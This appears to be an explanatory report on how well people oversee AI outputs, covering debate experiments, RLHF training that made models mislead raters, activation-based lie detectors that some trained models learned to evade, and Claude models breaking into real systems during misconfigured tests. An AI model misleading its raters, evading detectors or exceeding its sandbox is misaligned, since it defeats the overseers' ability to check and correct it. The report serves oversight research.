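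The people judging the answers might have learned more by doing their own research before reading the model's answer. If a person who is right 73% of the time and a model that is right 75% of the time make independent mistakes, the answers they agree on will be right 89% of the time. Where they disagree, the model will be right only about 53% of the time, so those are the answers to send to a specialist. Reading the model's answer first makes the person more likely to repeat its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

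Midway through the experiment, the researchers added a bonus of $15 for each correct answer and told new participants they could spend more than 20 minutes, but few did. Accuracy without suggestions was 74% both before and after the change, and people still became more confident in wrong answers. Different people took part before and after, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of pay.

Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple kinds of help on people without specialist knowledge. Experts, or a longer debate, might do better.

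### Early debates with human judges

The first experiments on debate with human judges found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text then chose between the answers, and reading the arguments did not make them more accurate. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments.

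Later experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024 were more encouraging. The debaters could read a story that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan's team also found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, a more persuasive adviser made judgments worse, because judges agreed with the adviser more often, including when the adviser was wrong.

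These experiments differ from the earlier ones in at least two ways that could explain the better results. The first debates had only one or two turns. Parrish and colleagues also compared debate with having no arguments at all, while the later experiments compared it with an adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Someone who always believed such an adviser would be right 50% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who always believed GPT-4 in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

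A developer deciding whether to use debate needs to know how it compares with a stronger alternative, a model that argues for the answer it thinks is correct. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten a leading model used this way.

When only the debaters can see the story, they can help the judge just by pointing to the relevant passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage too, which suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from judging it better. Help finding evidence would still be valuable to a reviewer with an hour to read 3,000 pages of logs, but less useful to one who has read all of a short proof and can't follow it.

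### Judges who start with the wrong belief

More recently, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate can change the minds of people who begin with a mistaken view, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. On the COVID-19 claims, debate improved accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Debate raised accuracy most among people who began with mainstream beliefs, by up to 15.2%, but it also raised accuracy by 4.7% among sceptics who had started out wrong.

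In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied how 507 people judged claims about ten little-known topics in science and technology. About half the people assigned to a topic began with a false general belief about it, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two specific claims, read a debate or heard from a single adviser, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Some people then discussed the question before giving a final answer.

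| | Correct before | Correct after debate or advice | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51% | 49% | No discussion |
| Debate | 41% | 58% | No discussion |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52% | 63% | 62% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50% | 54% | 57% |

Only the gain from debate, in the second row, was statistically significant. That gain may be overstated, because the debate group happened to start well below 50%, where even guessing again would be expected to improve accuracy. Finding a significant gain from debate but not from advice is also weaker evidence of a difference between them than a direct comparison. Final accuracy was nine percentage points higher with debate than with advice, but the 95% confidence interval, based on group sizes inferred from the percentages, runs from about 6 points lower to 24 points higher.

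Discussion seems to have helped little. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy hardly changed. Combining people's answers by vote did slightly better. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time, the highest accuracy in the experiment. Individuals who had read a debate were right about 61% of the time.

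Confidence predicted accuracy better than it does in lie detection. After a debate, people were at least 85% confident in only 28% of their judgments, and 75% of those judgments were right. A developer could accept those judgments and send the rest for a more expensive check.

Some developers might replace the human judge with a weaker AI model to save money. Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit from debate for AI judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic problems, and debate helped the weaker model judge answers in three of them. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead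 of just summarising them. Both conditions might also matter for people, but this experiment had no human judges. Adding rebuttals after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

These experiments mostly used models as their developers released them. Wen and colleagues trained models further and found that people then accepted more of the models' wrong answers. Their finding has become a standard example of training that makes a model more persuasive without making it more correct.

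The training used automatic stand-ins for human approval. For questions about stories, the reward came from another AI model, trained either for this task or on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that errors in this setup produced much of the effect. The training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The model that gave the rewards never saw the story. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. In one rerun, it gave the same letter, such as "A", for about 98% of the questions.

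Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used general chat preferences, with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to depend on several details of the setup.

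The critics did not rerun the other story experiment, the programming experiment or the tests with people. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They accept that training on human approval can encourage models to mislead people.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that cutting off long texts is common when computing power is limited. They hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document, and they still regard the deception as unintended.

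People in the original experiment accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, and the critique doesn't dispute this, but it does give good reason to doubt that ordinary training would have such a large effect. Even a hurried rater can search the story for a quoted sentence, which the reward model could not do. The setup more closely matches a rater who can't see the evidence or couldn't understand it, and extra time would not help that rater much.

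### The open question about reflection time

These three studies don't show how much a longer time limit would improve people's judgment of AI answers, because none of them randomly gave some people more time than others. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence before and after 20 minutes of research, but everyone had roughly the same time. Carro and colleagues varied the kind of help, and Wen and colleagues varied the model's training.

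These experiments therefore can't show whether more time to reflect is worth collecting fewer ratings, a question AISI leaves open. Suppose a rater picks the better of two answers 60% of the time after one minute, and the mistakes are random. A majority vote of ten such ratings, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right about 73% of the time. A single ten-minute rating would have to be right more often than that to be a better use of the time. If the raters all share the same mistake, the ten quick ratings will mostly repeat it, and a slower rating is worthwhile at a much lower accuracy, provided the extra time helps people notice the mistake.

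Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether extra time helps or hurts when the judge starts out believing the wrong answer. An average over all questions could hide any harm, because a judge who grows more confident in everything a model says will seem better informed whenever the model is right. A trial that randomises the time limit should report results separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

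## What to do where effort does not help

If a reviewer finds no more errors in an hour than in ten minutes, the extra 50 minutes are wasted, but another remedy may still help. Which one is worth trying depends on why accuracy stopped rising.

| Cause | Remedy | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | Get different evidence | Someone has to collect it | The evidence is wrong, or the AI system can influence it |
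| Noise | Average independent judges | Each extra judge costs as much as the first | The judges confer, or make the same mistakes |
| Shared error | Change the question | Someone has to find the error and test a new question | The new question leaves out something that mattered |
| No feedback | Mix in items with known answers | Making the items and judging them | Judges learn to recognise the items, or real ones are harder |
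| Overload | Shorten and focus the task | Nobody reviews the rest | The serious fault is in the rest |

When the signal is weak, only different evidence is likely to help much. Phone records, provenance records and interview questions that draw out contradictions all give the judge new evidence. The evidence should come from somewhere the AI system can't influence. If an agent writes both a program and the report on its tests, someone who reads the report learns little about whether the program works.

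Combining several people's judgments is easy, but it often improves accuracy less than expected. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people rated whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. A single rating was right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five ratings was right 80.6%. If the raters had made independent mistakes and every sentence had been equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. So raters tended to misjudge the same sentences, and adding more raters would probably have helped little.

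To change the question, a developer first has to know what people are getting wrong. They can collect the items that most judges got wrong and look for what those items have in common. If raters keep choosing the longer of two answers, the developer could ask them which one contains a factual error. Error-tolerant debate instead leaves the errors uncorrected and accepts only conclusions that would hold despite them.

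A company can measure how well a check works while it runs by adding items with known answers. Suppose it plants 20 known errors among every 1,000 items, which adds 2% to the reviewing. After 5,000 items it has 100 planted errors, enough to estimate a catch rate near 70% to within nine percentage points. The company can also give reviewers feedback by telling them straight afterwards which planted errors they missed. But planting errors makes errors more common, which can make reviewers more willing to flag items as wrong. Somebody also has to remove every planted error before it does harm.

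Shortening the task is sometimes unavoidable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of roughly 481 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each of these would have needed about 150,000 hours. An earlier search, which led to a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set that contained a fourth incident.

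A random sample of the discarded items can show whether a filter is missing common faults, but it is nearly useless for rare ones. If a reviewer reads 300 of the discarded transcripts and finds nothing, up to 1% of the rest, here 4.7 million transcripts, could still contain an incident.

### Tests and machine-checked proofs

Sometimes a machine can check the work instead of a person. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones, so it can't detect a fault that only other inputs trigger. A mathematical proof can cover every input, and a computer can check the proof line by line.

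Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, and released the proof in November 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the release consisted of a four-page note and code in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, with no paper. At 200 lines an hour, the pace Kemerer and Paulk recommend for reviewing code, a person would need more than 40 years of full-time work to read all 17 million lines. One independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

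The hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ, which turns one complex number into another. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a formal statement of it. In ordinary notation, it is roughly this:

Every complex zero of ζ other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part ½.

The checker shows that the proof proves this statement. A person has to judge whether the statement is the Riemann hypothesis, and that judgment could be wrong in two ways.

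- It could claim too much. Suppose someone forgot to exclude −2, −4 and −6. The statement would then be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. No valid proof of it could exist, so the mistake would probably come to light.
- It could claim too little. Suppose someone added a condition that the imaginary part of *s* lies between −1,000 and 1,000. Mathematicians settled that range decades ago. The checker would accept a proof of this much easier theorem without any warning.

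Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements in the release clause by clause. Besides the hypothesis itself, the release proves three statements about a related family of functions, and these statements did not come from Mathlib. Two of them are true only because a condition uses "greater than" rather than "greater than or equal to". With "greater than or equal to", they would be false, because they would also cover zeros that lie off the line.

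The day after the release, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which was the only one of the four that relied on human judgment. The code compiled. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly that statement. Several checkers, written separately in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

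The separate checkers matter because a checker can have bugs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions past bugs in Lean that let people prove 0 = 1. He also notes that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been wrong enough to retract.

Machine checking reduced the number of lines people had to check from 17 million to about 20. More effort probably helps with those 20, since an expert can look up each definition, remove a clause and see what changes, or derive a consequence everyone already knows is true. Mathematicians also had 167 years to agree on what the hypothesis means.

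Few other tasks start with an agreed statement of what has to be proved. Suppose a company asks for a proof that its sorting program always produces a list in order. A program that throws the list away and returns an empty one meets that requirement, so the company also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. For a program that registers users, it would have to think of requiring that no password ever reaches a log file. Most uninstructed reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues failed to notice a violation of this requirement. And nobody knows how to write a formal statement of what makes advice good.

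### Statistical rules in place of experts

Where nobody can state exactly what a right answer is, there may still be a record of past cases and how they turned out. A statistical rule uses that record to weight a few measurable cues:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a cue and each *w* is its weight. For an AI-written answer, the cues might be the number of unsourced claims and how often the model gives a different answer when asked again. If the score *S* exceeds a threshold, the rule rejects the answer.

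In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared such rules with clinicians' judgment and found that the rules generally did as well or better. In their 2000 review of 136 studies, which Kahneman and Klein cite, William Grove and colleagues found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, although the interview should have helped them.

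A rule is consistent, so it removes noise, and applying it to each item takes almost no work once someone has collected the cases and fitted the weights. But it can't use information the cues don't contain, so even a perfect weighting of the known cues would detect lies poorly.

Meehl also described the best-known weakness of rules. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this Friday because he goes every week. Someone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Unusual facts like this are hard to build into a rule because they rarely appear in past data. But people who may overrule a formula whenever a case seems special are likely to make too many exceptions.

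A more serious problem arises when an AI system is trained on the rule's scores because, unlike a patient's illness, the system's answers change in response to the rule. If the rule gives credit for citing sources, training will produce more citations, whether or not they support the claims. Weights that were right for the old answers can then be badly wrong for the new ones. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping the rule out of training and refitting it to fresh cases with known answers.

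### Letting people make the final decision

Most organisations that use AI to help with judgments leave the final decision to a person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

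People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations where the people were better to begin with, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Explaining the AI's answers or stating its confidence made no significant difference.

Two tasks from one study show the contrast. The study used the same design and an equally accurate AI system for both.

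| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Spotting fake reviews is a kind of lie detection, and people did about as badly at it as they usually do at detecting lies. If their mistakes and the AI's were independent, the two would have disagreed about nearly half the reviews. To reach 69% accuracy, people would have had to settle about six in ten of those disagreements correctly. Always siding with the AI would have settled about seven in ten correctly.

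The experiments behind these averages differed widely, and all were published by June 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations. Only three experiments divided the parts of a task between people and the AI in advance, so the pooled result is weak evidence about that arrangement.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

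Jain and colleagues chose between an AI system's verdict and people's verdict for each sentence. The AI checked each of 1,918 sentences 50 times, using web searches. Its verdict was its most common answer, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that answer. When confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers replaced the AI's verdict with people's majority verdict.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
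|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people judging the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People were worse overall but better on the sentences that the AI found hard. The gain from routing items like this is:

gain = *q* × (*h* − *a*)

Here *q* is the share of items that go to people, and *h* and *a* are the accuracy of people and of the AI on those items. In this experiment the gain was 0.146 × (0.713 − 0.605), or about 1.6 percentage points.

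The formula does not require people to improve with effort. Reviewers stuck at 71% accuracy help if the AI gets 60% on the same items, and do harm if a newer model gets 75%. A developer therefore needs to measure *h* and *a* on the items that people would receive, and again with every new model. The 1.6-point gain may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain.

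Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of helping people with the hard sentences. Showing them the AI's search results and the passages it had picked out raised the accuracy of single ratings from 69.3% to 73.3%. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict as well did not raise it significantly. Both kinds of help made people more accurate where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, people did worse if they saw its reasoning and verdict, but not if they saw only the evidence.

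When a larger group used the evidence, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%, up from 89.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. Experience seems to have helped with this task, at least among the people who came back. In a later round, practised raters without help got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

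Later results are less encouraging. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 people on eight sets of problems, such as spotting deception by a model or recognising that an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The majority answer from three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the problems, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%.

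None of the routing methods came close to that. Across 260 combinations of problems, confidence measures and forms of help, the best method for each combination scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. Routing needs a confidence measure that is low when the AI is wrong, and the measures that worked for checking facts were much less reliable here.

People also corrected a smaller share of the AI's errors when they had help from AI. The share fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when the model offered three possible answers in random order, and from 36.2% to 21.8% when a Gemini model split the problem into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. With either kind of help, people did worse at judging unsafe plans and better at judging safe ones, which suggests that the help made them more trusting. The researchers didn't assign the help at random, so other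 differences between the groups may explain part of this. They also report that people who took much longer were not consistently more accurate.

People and models make different mistakes, so their verdicts are worth combining. The errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI systems made different mistakes. A second opinion from a person can be worth more than one from another model, provided the person gives it before seeing the AI's verdict.

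### Training on easier tasks

If people can't judge a task reliably, a developer could train the model on a similar task that people can judge, and hope that what it learns carries over. For example, a model trained on short programs might write good long ones. This hope is reasonable because models often do well on tasks they weren't trained on.

Bowkis and colleagues give an example from safety research. Suppose a developer wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Such experiments are hard to judge, so the developer might instead train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because anyone can score those predictions. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Nobody could discover this by looking at the experiments it designs, because those experiments are still hard to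 judge.

A model that has learned what is true and a model that has learned what specialists will accept give the same answers wherever the specialists are right. They differ only where the specialists are wrong, and in those cases the specialists will prefer the second model. We therefore can't distinguish the two by high scores, even on every task that people can judge.

Models now write well, even though writing has no exact scoring rule. Bowkis and colleagues argue that writing is easy to supervise because people can recognise good writing, so success there is little evidence about tasks that people misjudge.

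They see two ways forward. Researchers could develop a theory that predicts how training on easier tasks carries over to harder ones, or they could find better ways to judge the hard tasks themselves. In the meantime, they suggest experiments on tasks that are hard for ordinary people but easy for specialists, and on finished research too recent for the model to have seen. Both have known answers, so researchers could measure whether training on the easier version worked. Success would be encouraging, but these experiments can only include tasks that somebody can judge.

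A reader made a more radical proposal in an online discussion with Bridgers, Jain and colleagues. Developers could build AI that allows for people's inconsistency when learning their values, rather than trying to make people more accurate. The AI would predict what a committee would decide, without one having to meet. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the predictions were right, and answered that people would have to check them, which would still rely on human judgment.

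### Detectors that read a model's internal states

Another approach looks inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and these often differ between honest and deceptive answers. A method known as SOLiD uses the difference to decide which answers deserve an expensive review:

1. Researchers fit a simple formula, the detector, to the activations from answers already labelled truthful or deceptive.
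2. The detector scores each new answer and flags those above a threshold.
3. Flagged answers go to a trusted, expensive reviewer. The others go to a cheap reviewer who is easier to fool.
4. The model trains on the preferences of both reviewers.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models of different sizes. When the detector flagged 99% of deceptive answers in the training data, 34% of the smallest Llama model's answers after training were deceptive and escaped the detector. The share was 14% for the largest Llama model, which had about 400 times as many parameters. Larger models seem to separate honest and deceptive answers more clearly in their activations.

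*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), which introduced the method, found that models lied more after training when the detector's threshold was set so that it caught fewer lies.

The detector also needs the right training data. When trained on the same kind of conversation it later judged, it caught 90% of lies and wrongly flagged only 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. When trained on other collections of lies, it wrongly flagged 4% to 14% of Llama's honest answers and 43% to 67% of Qwen's. The lies in these experiments were easy to spot, so anyone reading the conversations could have done better than the detector. The experiments don't show how well it would catch lies that a reader can't see.

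SOLiD assumes that the trusted reviewer is good at recognising lies. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive, and the detector flags 90 of the deceptive answers and 18 of the honest ones. A reviewer who has only the text, and does as well as people usually do at judging strangers, would recognise 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. That reviewer would approve 11 of the flagged honest answers, but also 48 of the flagged lies. Rejecting all 108 flagged answers would block all 90 flagged lies and lose 18 honest answers.

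Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a version that rejects every flagged answer without review, and it worked about as well as the original. This approach depends on the detector raising few false alarms. If it flagged half of the honest answers, rejecting them all would discard 450 good answers, and having a weak reviewer check them wouldn't solve the problem either.

Routing also gives reviewers more time for each answer. A reviewer with 100 hours has six minutes per answer when checking 1,000 answers, but nearly an hour when checking 108. If accuracy levels off after six minutes, the extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it for a different kind of effort, such as checking the answer against the model's logs or asking a specialist. Routing to a reviewer whose accuracy has levelled off is worthwhile if the reviewer is already more accurate than the detector on the flagged answers, or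 if the shorter list leaves time to gather better evidence.

### Limiting what the AI can do

If no remedy makes the verdict good enough, a developer can limit the harm a wrong verdict would do. For example, the developer might let an AI agent draft payments but not send them, or let it work only on a copy of a database.

Some risk assessments already rely on what models cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and its first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's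 safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited may not hold for the next model. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Tests of models' intentions are not yet good enough to replace the argument from limited capability. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the existing tests.

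Limiting how a model is used lets people judge its surroundings instead of the model itself, which is usually easier. An engineer can check whether an agent has an internet connection, even though nobody can see whether it would misuse one. The engineer still has to make that check; in the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and the connection was real.

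Limits also make a model less useful, and the pressure to relax them grows as the model becomes more capable. If a company allows an agent to send payments under £100, people will soon ask it to raise the limit to £1,000 to save more time. The company should agree only if it has new evidence that people or tests catch enough of the mistakes, because a year without a known incident may only mean that nobody noticed one.

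### From measurement to remedy: a worked example

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to write 1,000 discharge summaries a week, which tell patients and their family doctors what medicines the patient should take. About 40 contain a serious medication error. A hospital doctor spends five minutes checking each summary, and the hospital's managers wonder whether 15 minutes would be better.

It runs a trial with summaries in which pharmacists have planted errors, and randomly assigns the time limits.

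| Time limit | Errors caught | Correct summaries queried | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 45% | 5% | 1.5 |
| 5 minutes | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |
| 15 minutes | 61% | 5% | 1.9 |

With 1,000 independent judgments of faulty summaries at each time limit, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of the last ten minutes runs from about −3 to +5 percentage points. Even a five-point gain wouldn't justify tripling the time, so the hospital investigates why the extra time helps so little, if at all.

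Doctors who unknowingly see the same summary twice give the same verdict 94% of the time, so noise is not the main problem. They also do as well at the end of a session as at the start. They catch 95% of the errors that are visible in the summary, such as a drug that appears twice, but only 25% of wrong doses that look plausible, because the summary doesn't show what dose the patient was supposed to get. When the hospital puts the prescription chart next to the summary, doctors catch 85% of the wrong doses, and the check takes eight minutes.

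| Option | Doctors' hours a week | Errors missed, of 40 | Correct summaries queried, of 960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor, 5 minutes | 83 | 16 | 48 |
| One doctor, 15 minutes | 250 | 16 | 48 |
| Two doctors, 5 minutes each | 167 | 11 | 94 |
| One doctor with the chart, 8 minutes | 133 | 4 | 48 |

The chart is the best choice. Using two doctors, with either able to query a summary, would cost more and still miss most of the wrong doses, because neither doctor can see the correct dose. Software could compare the doses automatically and save more time, but someone would have to tell it which differences are mistakes and which are changes a doctor made on purpose.

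The check would still miss four errors a week, or about 200 a year. A pharmacist or family doctor may notice most of them in time. But people with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and a daily dose can kill them. So the hospital decides that doctors will write the summaries for the 50 patients a week on drugs like this. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 17 hours a week.

The hospital also keeps planting ten errors a week and removes them before any summary goes out. After ten weeks it can estimate the catch rate to within about six percentage points. When the supplier updates the AI system, the hospital restarts the count and has pharmacists check a sample of the new summaries, in case the updated system makes errors that the chart doesn't reveal.
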